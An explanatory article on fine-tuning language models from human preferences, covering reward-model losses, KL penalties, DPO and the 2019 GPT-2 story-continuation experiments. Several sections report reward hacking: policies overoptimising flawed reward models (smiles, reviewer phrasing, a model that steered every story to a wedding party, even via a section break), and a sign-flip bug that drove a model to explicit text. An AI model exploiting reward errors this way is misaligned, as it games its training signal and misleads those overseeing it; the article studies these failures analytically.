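# Fine-tuning language models on human preferences: how learned preferences transfer between tasks, and how they change the tone, style and content of text

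## How human preferences are turned into a training signal

Fine-tuning on human preferences is a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by sampling one token after another. Developers first pretrain the model to predict a large amount of existing text. The pretrained model writes fluently, but it can also produce the kinds of text in its training data that nobody would want as an answer. Preference fine-tuning then shifts the probabilities towards the kind of text people choose when comparing several candidates. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

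Human preferences are useful for training because judging text is easier than specifying what makes it good. Nobody has a formula for "vividly descriptive", but most readers can pick the more vivid of two paragraphs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone and creativity rarely have one correct answer for a model to imitate. They add that the method has survived the arrival of automatic rewards because a program can check a sum or run code, but such checks do not capture style.

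Training on human preferences raises two worries. People give their preferences on one kind of text, and developers then rely on the resulting judgements for many other kinds. The text people prefer may also differ from the alternatives in mood, length or flattery as well as in quality, so training may change those traits too. Both worries depend on the details of the training method, most of which dates from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). In that work, researchers at OpenAI trained the company's GPT-2 model to continue stories in a happy or descriptive style and to write summaries.

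### From a choice to a score

Data collection starts with a prompt x, such as the opening lines of a story. A frozen copy of the language model, called the reference model ρ, generates several responses. A person, called a labeller, picks the best one, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Ziegler and colleagues showed four responses at a time so that labellers could compare more responses for each prompt they read. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used pairs drawn from several models and from human-written summaries.

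An earlier version of the 2019 work asked labellers to score responses from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between them. Good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's text changed during training. Choices are also noisy. On the happy-continuation task, two labellers picked the same one of four responses 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The next step turns the choices into a number. A reward model, r, is usually a copy of the language model whose final layer, which would normally produce token probabilities, gives way to one that outputs a single score r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the labels. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1952 statistics literature on paired comparisons:

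P(labeller picks y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. Writing y⁺ for the response the labeller picked and y⁻ for the one she rejected:

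pairwise loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

With four candidates y₀ to y₃, one of which is the picked response y⁺, the same idea gives a "softmax" loss:

four-way loss = −log [ exp r(x, y⁺) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ]

The sum covers all four candidates, including the chosen one. With only two candidates, the loss reduces to the pairwise loss. In both cases, training averages the loss over all the labels.

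Suppose a story breaks off as a traveller knocks at a farmhouse door. In response A the farmer smiles and waves her in, and in response B he shouts that he is busy. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, a difference of 1.0, so the predicted chance that a labeller looking for the happier continuation picks A is σ(1.0), about 0.73. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong, because its size equals the probability the model gave to the response the labeller did not pick. With two more candidates scored at 0.0 and −0.4, the probability of A among the four falls to 0.53, and the loss if the labeller picks A is 0.63.

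Ziegler and colleagues print the four-way loss without its minus sign, and Stiennon and colleagues omit the sign from the pairwise loss. Minimising either expression as printed would give the highest scores to the texts that labellers rejected. The trained models clearly learned to favour the texts that labellers preferred, so the omission is a notational error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) prints the pairwise loss with the minus sign.

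These losses do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding five points to the scores of both A and B leaves every predicted choice the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that the predictions stay the same when any constant that depends only on the prompt is added. Scores are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model averages 2 on stories and 1 on news summaries, the summaries are not necessarily worse. To keep the units stable, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own text. The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that all labellers share a single scale of preference, which Liu and colleagues count among the method's main statistical difficulties.

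### Training against the score, and the penalty for drifting

The language model being trained to score well is called the policy, π. It begins as an exact copy of the reference model. The policy writes a response, the frozen reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected while limiting how far any one update can change the policy. In the 2019 experiments, the policy wrote 2 million responses, while 5,000 preference labels were enough for the style tasks. The reward model therefore scored 400 responses for every human label, which gave any quirk in it many chances to affect the policy.

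The policy does not train on r alone. It trains on a penalised reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly differences between them are penalized. The logarithm is natural, so it is measured in nats. If a response's probability rises from one in a million under the reference model to one in a thousand under the policy, the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9 nats. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, that rise lowers the response's score by 0.69 points. The average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(π, ρ), and the deduction, β log(π/ρ), is called the KL penalty.

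The KL penalty serves three purposes in Ziegler and colleagues' work. It preserves some variety in the output, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Labellers in the style tasks judged only style, so the penalty was also needed there to keep the text coherent and on topic. Because runs with the same penalty coefficient β could drift by quite different amounts, the team sometimes set a target KL divergence in nats and adjusted β by at most 2% per update, raising it whenever the policy had drifted beyond the target.

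For a fixed reward model one can write down the policy that maximises the average of R:

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the formula is often written as π ∝ ρ·exp(r/β). Rearranging the definitions shows that the average of R for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π_opt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with ρ as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence.

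In the farmhouse example, the friendly response A scores 1.0 higher than the gruff response B. Suppose the reference model is four times as likely to produce B as A. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by e, about 2.7, so B is still more likely. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and A becomes roughly 5,500 times as likely as B. In practice, training stops short of the optimum the formula describes. Ziegler and colleagues compared a small test policy with an estimate of the optimum and found a significant gap after 2 million responses, though longer training closed most of it.

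The exponential also explains many of the later problems, because it acts on the score regardless of which feature of the text produced it. Suppose labellers were asked only to pick happy continuations, but the ones they picked also tended to contain more dialogue, and the reward model came to give dialogue 0.2 points. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises the probability of a text with dialogue, relative to an equally happy one without it, by a factor of e² (about seven) compared with the reference model.

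### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum also works backwards. Solved for the score, it reads r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x)/ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the pairwise loss needs only their difference. So it cancels, leaving a loss that contains nothing but the two language models:

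DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x)/ρ(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x)/ρ(y⁻|x) ] )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on stored preference labels, as in ordinary supervised learning, with no separate reward model and no fresh sampling during training. Each step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the reference model and the rejected one less so, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. A policy trained this way can also rank texts, using β log(π/ρ) as an implicit reward, where π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give a response and β is a constant.

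Implicit and explicit reward models may not rank responses equally well on data unlike their training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same labels. The implicit models were less accurate when the responses had been paraphrased or translated, apparently because raising the probability of one wording does not necessarily raise that of another with the same meaning. On mathematics and code, they did as well as the explicit models or better. But *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward model did consistently worse when the task stayed the same and only the source text changed, from Reddit posts to news articles. On this evidence, which kind transfers better depends on how the new data differ from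 the training data.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

When researchers say that preference training "generalises", they can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Sometimes the claim is that the reward model ranks texts correctly on a task it was not trained on. To test this, researchers collect new preference labels on that task and, without retraining the reward model, count how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. Razin and colleagues define this accuracy as the share of pairs ordered correctly, with a tie counting as half, so guessing earns 0.5. This test does not involve a policy. The accuracy should be compared with how often people agree with each other. Researchers in the Stiennon group agreed on only 73% of summary pairs, so a reward model that scores 70% against labels like those has little room to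 improve.

A stronger claim is that the reward model stays reliable on the new task while a policy trains against it. This is harder, as Liu and colleagues explain, because the reward model overrates some responses, and a policy trained to raise its score will find those as well as the good ones. Training itself also causes a distribution shift by moving the policy towards text that was rare or absent among the labelled examples. The KL penalty slows this shift but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. If training goes on too long, the score may keep rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that a high score is never enough and that people must judge the final system on fresh examples.

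The best evidence here comes from training a policy and having people, or at least judges with no part in the training, assess its output. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares reward models this way with a clean design. It trains four policies from the same starting point with the same prompts and settings, so that only the frozen reward model differs, and it uses evaluators independent of all four. A single comparison at the end of training can still miss a decline that sets in later, so it is better to assess the policies at several distances from the reference model.

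Reward models that rank replies about equally well can differ greatly as training signals, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *R-Align*. They used two public reward models, both of which write out a reason before giving a verdict, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs. The reward models' accuracies on three standard benchmarks differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The team attributes the collapse to a reward model that was often right for the wrong reasons, for instance picking a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of that model's correct verdicts came with a reason that did not match the reference explanation, against 40% for the other model. The difference between the two policies is clear, but the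 explanation for it is less certain, because another AI model graded the reasons and only two reward models were compared.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that one with a higher benchmark score did not necessarily produce a better policy. Training with the smallest reward model tended to raise scores through longer responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that plain accuracy counts every misordered pair as equally bad, although some mistakes do not harm the policy and a few even help it. Weighting mistakes by harm usually made accuracy a better predictor of the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

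The last claim is about spillover, where behaviour that training rewarded in one setting appears in another. This can happen even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. For example, labellers may really enjoy jokes in casual chat, and the policy may then start joking in summaries of contracts. The mathematics above neither requires spillover nor rules it out. Training computes both the average of R and the KL penalty on the training prompts only, so the policy's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the network, which uses the same parameters for every prompt, generalises from training.

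Researchers can detect spillover by measuring how often a behaviour appears, before and after training, on prompts where it was not rewarded. A convincing test also needs a control policy trained identically except for the reward in question, because another change in the same run could have caused the difference. Commercial systems seldom come with such a control. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that when it updates ChatGPT, it often tests many small adjustments to training independently and then combines them into a single model for release.

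## The 2019 experiments on happy and descriptive story continuations

Ziegler and colleagues trained separate policies for happy and for vividly descriptive story continuations. Both tasks are small enough that one can trace a preference from the labellers' instructions to the generated text. The happiness experiment also includes an early test of transfer, because the team trained one fiction policy with a reward based on product reviews.

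### From the instructions to the stories

The team started with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web pages, and trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels, to get the reference model. Each prompt was a BookCorpus excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens that began and ended at a full stop. The policy wrote 24 more tokens, enough for a sentence or two. So that labellers could compare whole sentences, the team showed them only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the text there. During training, a continuation without such a full stop scored −1, one standard deviation below the reference model's average, regardless of its mood.

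The labellers came through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and learned each task from written instructions and about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves. For sentiment, they had to choose the "most positive and happy continuation", considering the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood implied by events. They had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it was cheerful. For descriptiveness, they judged how many physical details a continuation had and how vivid they were. The best continuations would give "a strong sense of what the scene looks, sounds, or smells like", and abstract facts didn't count.

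The team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent, and set the target KL divergence at 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token. A typical continuation from the happy policy is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under that policy as under the reference model. At 6 nats the factor is about 400, so the descriptive policy had to stay much closer to ordinary fiction. The released code uses slightly different settings. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced the experiments from that code, the target is 6 nats for both tasks and β starts at 0.15.

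In one of the sentiment prompts, three characters terrified of some villains walk up to a police counter, where a senior constable is studying papers. In one continuation from the untuned model, they ask to speak to the police officer. In one from the tuned policy, the constable "stood up and smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them".

In one of the descriptiveness prompts, a woman called Ailia asks whether it is safe to travel, then looks behind her for pursuers. The untuned model continues, "There were no signs of anyone." The tuned policy writes, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight. Her body was tense." The tuned continuation is much easier to picture, but it names a character, Kaya, who does not appear in the prompt.

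Ziegler and colleagues print nine random continuations for each style, which show that the policies had learned something narrower than the instructions described. Seven of the nine happy continuations mention a smile, compared with none of the untuned model's nine. All nine descriptive continuations mention a part of the body (eyes, hands, lips, a wrinkled nose), compared with one of the untuned model's nine. None of the descriptive continuations mentions a smell, and they include little scenery beyond moonlight. Nine samples are too few to measure how often these habits occur, but the pattern makes sense, because a smile is an easy way to make almost any scene happier in 24 tokens, and any story with a character has a face or a hand to describe.

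### How much the labellers liked the results

To compare two policies, the team took 1,024 excerpts from the BookCorpus test set and had three labellers judge the policies' continuations of each one. The policy that most of them preferred won the excerpt. The table gives the share of excerpts won by the policy trained on 5,000 labels.

| Opponent of the policy trained on 5,000 labels | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
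|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on 20,000 labels | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 labels collected online | 50% | 48% |
| Policy trained on the Amazon-review reward | 77% | not compared |

Quadrupling the number of labels brought no clear gain. With 1,024 excerpts, chance can move a win rate about three percentage points up or down, so 47% and 48% are hard to distinguish from an even split. Results also vary between training runs, and the team had no estimate of how much. With 2,500 labels, the sentiment policy still worked, but the descriptiveness policy did badly. The team attributed that bad result to randomness in reinforcement learning.

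Collecting labels online made no clear difference either. In the offline version, labellers judged only text from the reference model, before training had changed the policy. In the online version, they also judged new text from the policy during training, and the team repeatedly retrained the reward model on the growing set of labels. Online collection should help if the policy starts producing text that the reward model scores inaccurately. Here the offline reward model apparently remained good enough even for text far from what the labellers had seen. This is modest evidence that a reward model for a simple style can keep working despite the distribution shift caused by training a policy against it.

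OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), states that the win rates for the tuned models come from "the same human labelers used to train them". Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation perilous, because a model can learn the quirks of the labelling process along with the quality the researchers wanted. The labellers were also judging only happiness or vividness. An 88% win rate means that they judged the tuned story happier 88% of the time, but a reader who wanted a tense scene at the police station might prefer the untuned version.

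How far can one trust the labellers' idea of happiness? The researchers took 100 sentiment questions that several labellers had answered and had two authors of the paper answer each one as well. An author and a labeller picked the same continuation 44% of the time and two authors did so 62% of the time, compared with the 38% already mentioned for two labellers. (The main text of the paper gives 38% as the rate between authors and labellers, but the detailed figures in the appendix show that it is the rate between labellers.)

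A rough model helps interpret these numbers. Suppose one of the four continuations really is the happiest, each person picks it with probability p, and mistakes fall evenly on the other three. Two people with the same p then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²/3. Solving for p gives 0.56 for the labellers and 0.78 for the authors. The model then predicts that an author and a labeller should agree 47% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the observed 44%. So the labellers seem to have had much the same idea of what "happy" means as the authors, but to have applied it less carefully. Such errors average out over thousands of labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, however, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the authors, which suggests that they were applying a different standard. Collecting more labels would not correct that difference.

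Hugging Face's rebuilt version produced nearly the same learning curves as the original code on both style tasks, although the team had to replace book data because OpenAI's files were partly corrupted or lost. The match supports the description of the training, but it does not show whether new readers would share the labellers' preferences, because the curves track quantities such as the reward model's score. Such runs can also be sensitive to changes in the setup. With a larger GPT-2 and another software library's version of Adam, the routine that updates the network's parameters, one sentiment run reached a KL divergence of 17.5 nats.

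### Why 5,000 labels were enough

A choice among four continuations carries at most two bits of information, so 5,000 choices carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as a 200-word text file. That is far too little to teach a network what happiness looks like in fiction, but it could be enough to pick out something the network already represents.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest this explanation for sentiment, citing an earlier paper co-written by one of them, Alec Radford. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it, here as 4,096 numbers. It was trained only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

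The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using those 4,096 numbers, and found that almost all of its accuracy came from one of them. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this "sentiment unit" alone was 92.3% accurate, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 numbers together. On another set of film-review sentences, the classifier needed only about a dozen labelled examples to match established systems trained on the full dataset. The network had learned to track sentiment because doing so helps to predict what a reviewer will write next, so the researchers needed labels only to find the unit that tracked it.

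The unit also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held its value at +1, the model wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it complained about broken products and wasted money. The negative reviews still sometimes contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues thought this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

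GPT-2 is a different kind of network, a transformer, and it learned from web pages and novels. Radford and colleagues warned that a model's representations depend heavily on its training text, and that a model trained on books should not be expected to capture the exact sentiment of a product review. The 2017 result alone therefore does not show that GPT-2 had anything similar.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of open models. They recorded the smallest GPT-2's internal activity, a list of numbers, as it read 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives in made-up film reviews. An algorithm sorted the recordings into two clusters without using the positive and negative labels, and the line between the clusters' centres gave a "sentiment direction". When the team placed words from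 ordinary web text along this direction, the words at one extreme were mostly negative and those at the other were mostly positive. In Pythia, removing the sentiment direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real film-review sentences by 76%, so the model was using it.

However, a direction found on artificial reviews carried over only partly to real ones. With the best-performing method, swapping the value along that direction between a positive and a negative text reversed Pythia's prediction every time on the artificial reviews, but only 53.5% of the time on real sentences.

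A direction like this would make sentiment easy for a reward model to learn. The model's final layer is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, 1,280 of them in the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. If sentiment already lies along one direction, much of the training consists of finding the weights that measure it. The rest of the network can change too, but 5,000 labels in batches of eight give it only 625 small updates.

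Much newer models have similar structure. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that pretraining produces these representations because they help a network predict human text, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. The main direction of variation among the representations had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how positive each emotion is. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two small open models and got correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83.

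*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) recovers a positive–negative axis from about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine emotions, without labels for which emotions are positive. The models in the two correlation studies had already been trained as assistants after pretraining, so the results on the 2017 network, GPT-2 and Pythia are better evidence for the claim that pretraining alone is enough.

None of this work covers descriptiveness. A network that predicts novels well presumably distinguishes physical description from dialogue, because different words follow each. But for the 2019 model, the only evidence that vividness was equally easy to find is that 5,000 labels were enough for that task too.

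Steering a model towards the right mood doesn't by itself produce good prose. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards joy or anger as it wrote. Human raters easily told the two sets of texts apart by mood, but they gave the joyful texts an average of 8.45 for coherence on a ten-point scale and the angry ones 2.43. The KL penalty in the 2019 method prevents much of this loss of coherence.

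### Fiction trained on a reward from Amazon reviews

Before paying for human labels, Ziegler and colleagues wanted to test their method on a reward they could calculate exactly. They trained a small six-layer network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its output as a "mock" sentiment reward for story continuations:

r_s(x, y) = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

Here p is the classifier's probability that the prompt and continuation together are a positive review. A continuation that brings p to 95% scores about 2.9, and one that leaves it at 50% scores zero. The reviews came from the same collection that Radford and colleagues used in 2017.

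In the first experiment, a program played the labeller and always picked the continuation with the highest r_s. A 124-million-parameter policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices before training on the learned reward worked nearly as well as training on r_s directly, whereas 5,000 human labels were enough for the main sentiment task. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the simulated experiment used a smaller policy and tracked the exact score, while human labellers only had to notice which continuation was happier. The result is still a reason to take "5,000 labels are enough" to mean that labellers could see no improvement beyond 5,000, not that the reward model had learned all it could.

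The team then used the mock reward r_s to train a policy to continue fiction, and compared it with the policy trained on 5,000 human choices. Labellers preferred the continuations from the policy trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts.

The printed samples suggest why. In a scene where Ailia rises to face a man called Gunnar, the review-trained policy wrote, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The policy trained on human labels wrote, "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." In a conversation about a local politician, the review-trained policy added, "I love that story. You should read it again." The review-trained policy's lines are positive in the way a satisfied customer's review is. Words such as "love" and "enjoy" are good evidence that an Amazon review is favourable, so the classifier scores them highly, and the policy learned to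 have fictional characters say them. Some of its other samples would pass as ordinary fiction, and one is about a kidnapping.

Positive sentiment carried over from product reviews to novels, but much of the effect was lost and the text took on a reviewer's manner. The published comparisons never set the review-trained policy against the untuned model, which would be the most direct test of transfer, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate. The human-label policy's 88% win rate against the untuned model corresponds to a gap of log(0.88/0.12), or 2.0, and its 77% win rate against the review-trained policy corresponds to a gap of 1.2. If a single scale fits all three, the review-trained policy is 0.8 above the untuned model and would beat it about 69% of the time. By this estimate, the review reward produced roughly two-fifths of the improvement that human labels did.

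The experiment cannot show how much the change from reviews to fiction contributed to the defeat of the review-based policy, because Amazon customers were rating products, while Scale's labellers were judging the moods of characters and events. The review classifier was also a much smaller network than the GPT-2 reward model, and Scale supplied both the evaluators and the labels used to train the winning policy. A cleaner test would be to have the same labellers pick the happiest of several product reviews, train the same kind of reward model on their choices, and then use it on fiction.

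Later researchers have corrected this kind of mismatch before relying on a classifier. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) describes a study of emotion in stories. The standard emotion labels came from Reddit comments, so the researchers first adapted the classifier with 12,000 sentences of literary prose and had people check 1,000 of them. They were only measuring emotion, whereas the 2019 team trained a policy against its unadapted classifier, which makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful.

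The Amazon experiment is the only one in the 2019 paper that moves a reward from one kind of text to another. The team trained separate reward models on human preferences for happiness, descriptiveness and each of two kinds of summary. They did not test the happiness model on summarisation, so the paper does not show whether a learned preference for happy fiction would affect how the model scores news summaries.

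### The sign-flip bug

While the project was under way, someone reorganised part of the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The policy should have been trying to maximise

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Suppose the mistake had simply reversed all of R. The policy would then have been maximising

−r + β log(π/ρ)

The policy would have received reward for text that labellers disliked, and more reward for every nat of divergence from the reference model. The easiest way to diverge is to write strings of words to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, so the policy would have produced gibberish. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a reversed reward usually has this effect, and a researcher would notice it at once.

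But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. OpenAI has not published the faulty code. A plausible reconstruction appears in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer. On their account, the reversed sign occurred in two places, inside the calculation of the penalty and again in the calculation of the total:

R_bug = −[ r + β log(π/ρ) ] = −r − β log(π/ρ)

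The penalty changed sign twice, so it remained a penalty, while the score r changed sign once. This fits the published description, in which the text stayed natural while its content got worse. Reversing each term once would have rewarded drift, as in the gibberish case. With the faulty reward, the best policy is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β) instead of ρ·exp(r/β). Its output still reads like a novel, but it favors continuations that the reward model scores low.

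Hugging Face's explanation of the code gives the penalty for each token as β times the log ratio, but omits the required minus sign. Hugging Face's program still matched the original curves.

The text that the reward model scored lowest depended on the labellers' instructions, which said to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. According to Ziegler and colleagues, when the "happy" reward was reversed, the policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. A reversed "happy" reward might otherwise have been expected to produce sad stories.

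A rule like that produces an extreme score under the four-way loss from the previous section. Suppose three ordinary continuations all score 0 and labellers pick a gloomy fourth 10% of the time, perhaps because they disagree about its mood. The gloomy one then gets a fitted score of log(3 × 0.1/0.9), or −1.1. If the fourth continuation is explicit and labellers pick it only 1% of the time, by mistake, its score is −3.5. Labellers disagree less about a flat prohibition than about gloom, so the prohibited text gets the lowest score.

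Reversing the reward turns that gap into an advantage. At β = 1, the optimum would raise the odds of the explicit text against the gloomy one by a factor of 11 compared with the reference model. At β = 0.15, the starting value in the released code, the factor is about nine million. (The published account mentions "very low ratings", so the faulty run may have used the project's earlier scale of 1 to 10. Labellers would then have put explicit text at the bottom directly, with the same result.)

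The policy was also moving towards a kind of writing that its reference model could already produce. That model had trained on BookCorpus, and Radford and colleagues had noted in 2017 that romance and fantasy were the most common genres in the collection of books used for such work. The KL penalty stays small when the policy moves towards text that is already fairly probable under the reference model. The descriptiveness instructions, by comparison, have no clause about explicit content, so the same bug in that task would presumably have produced vague sentences full of abstract facts and attracted little attention.

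The instruction asked labellers to judge both how happy a text was and whether it was acceptable at all, but the reward model gave a single number for both. This did no harm while the sign was right, because sad and explicit text both lowered the reward. But explicit text differed from sad text only in scoring even lower, so once the sign was wrong, it earned a higher reward than sad text.

Further human feedback would have made things worse. Jai and Writer describe a loop in which labellers kept marking the explicit samples down. Each judgement trained the reward model to score such text lower, and the reversed sign turned those low scores into a stronger incentive to write it. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested a mechanism like the "Andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop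 the production line. It would have let any labeller who saw what the model was writing halt the training.

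## The sentiment model that always ended at a wedding party

Training too hard on a sentiment reward can also cause problems, even if the reward has the right sign. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the website of the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that OpenAI researchers accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. This happened while Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was at OpenAI. Whatever the prompt, the text ended up describing a wedding party. The model usually reached the party through a reasonable turn in the plot, but at least once it broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

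This is a second-hand account with no published data. The post's author heard it from Christiano and introduces the retelling with "It was something like this". Without the samples, the reward model or the training settings, nobody can say how often weddings appeared or how far the policy had drifted. The team also tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so "whatever the prompt" means any scene from a novel. The post carries a correction to the separate claim that RLHF caused the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model probably trained in a different way. The wedding story doesn't depend on that claim.

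A commenter below the post, apparently Christiano, blames the reward model. It was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding got the highest score however the story began. A reward for answering a user's request works differently, because the best answer changes with the request.

### How one subject can take over

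The formula for the best policy, π ∝ ρ·exp(r/β), shows how this could happen. We can sort all possible continuations of a story into three groups and assume the reward model gives every text in a group the same score. The last three columns give each group's share of the best policy's output.

| Continuation | Share under the reference model | Score | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
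| Wedding | 0.1% | 4 | 2% | 20% | 99% |
| Other happy text | 20% | 2 | 63% | 74% | 0.9% |
| Neutral text | 79.9% | 0 | 34% | 5% | 0.0002% |

At β = 0.5, for example, the weights are 0.001·e⁸ = 2.98 for weddings, 0.2·e⁴ = 10.92 for other happy text and 0.80 for neutral text. Weddings make up 20% of the total, 14.70. They overtake all other happy text once β falls below about 0.38.

Suppose readers find weddings no happier than other happy text, so the correct score is 2. If the reward model gave weddings that score, they would make up only 0.5% of the output at β = 0.2. Its two-point error raises their share to 99%. As β falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the average reward model score rises from 2.3 to 4.0, while the happiness readers would report rises only from 1.9 to 2.0. Each story is still happy, so the fault is visible only to someone who reads several of them. The reward model can't detect it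 because it scores one text at a time.

A KL penalty of ordinary strength does not rule out a policy that writes only about weddings. If one in 1,000 of the reference model's samples is about a wedding, such a policy could keep the full variety of those samples with a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This is below the 2019 sentiment policy's target of 10 nats. That policy's samples converged on smiles instead, perhaps because a smile is easier than a wedding to fit into almost any scene within 24 tokens.

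The toy example leaves out the prompt. A wedding is a likely development in a story about an engaged couple and a very unlikely one in a story about a submarine battle. If its probability in the submarine story is one in a billion under the reference model, weddings make up 0.01% of the output at β = 0.2, but about 71% at β = 0.1. So a policy might at first settle on different subjects for different prompts, and a single subject would take over everywhere only as optimisation became stronger. *Mysteries of mode collapse* suggested the same progression.

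The formula can also account for the section break. If a wedding gets the same score whether it follows a break or grows out of the plot, the formula multiplies the probability of both routes by the same factor. The policy then uses the break as often, relative to the other route, as the reference model would. In the middle of a submarine battle, a new chapter that opens at a wedding may well be more probable than a wedding on board. The post's author saw the break as a possible example of power-seeking, because it frees the policy from the constraints of the earlier text. They predicted that breaks would become more common when the prompt offered no short, plausible route to a wedding, and with further optimisation. The formula predicts the first result without assuming power-seeking. With further optimisation, it predicts more weddings overall but no change in the share that follow a break.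 As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated this.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every output some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few outputs. That is true but not very reassuring, because the probability can be tiny. In the table, neutral text at β = 0.2 has a probability of only about two in a million.

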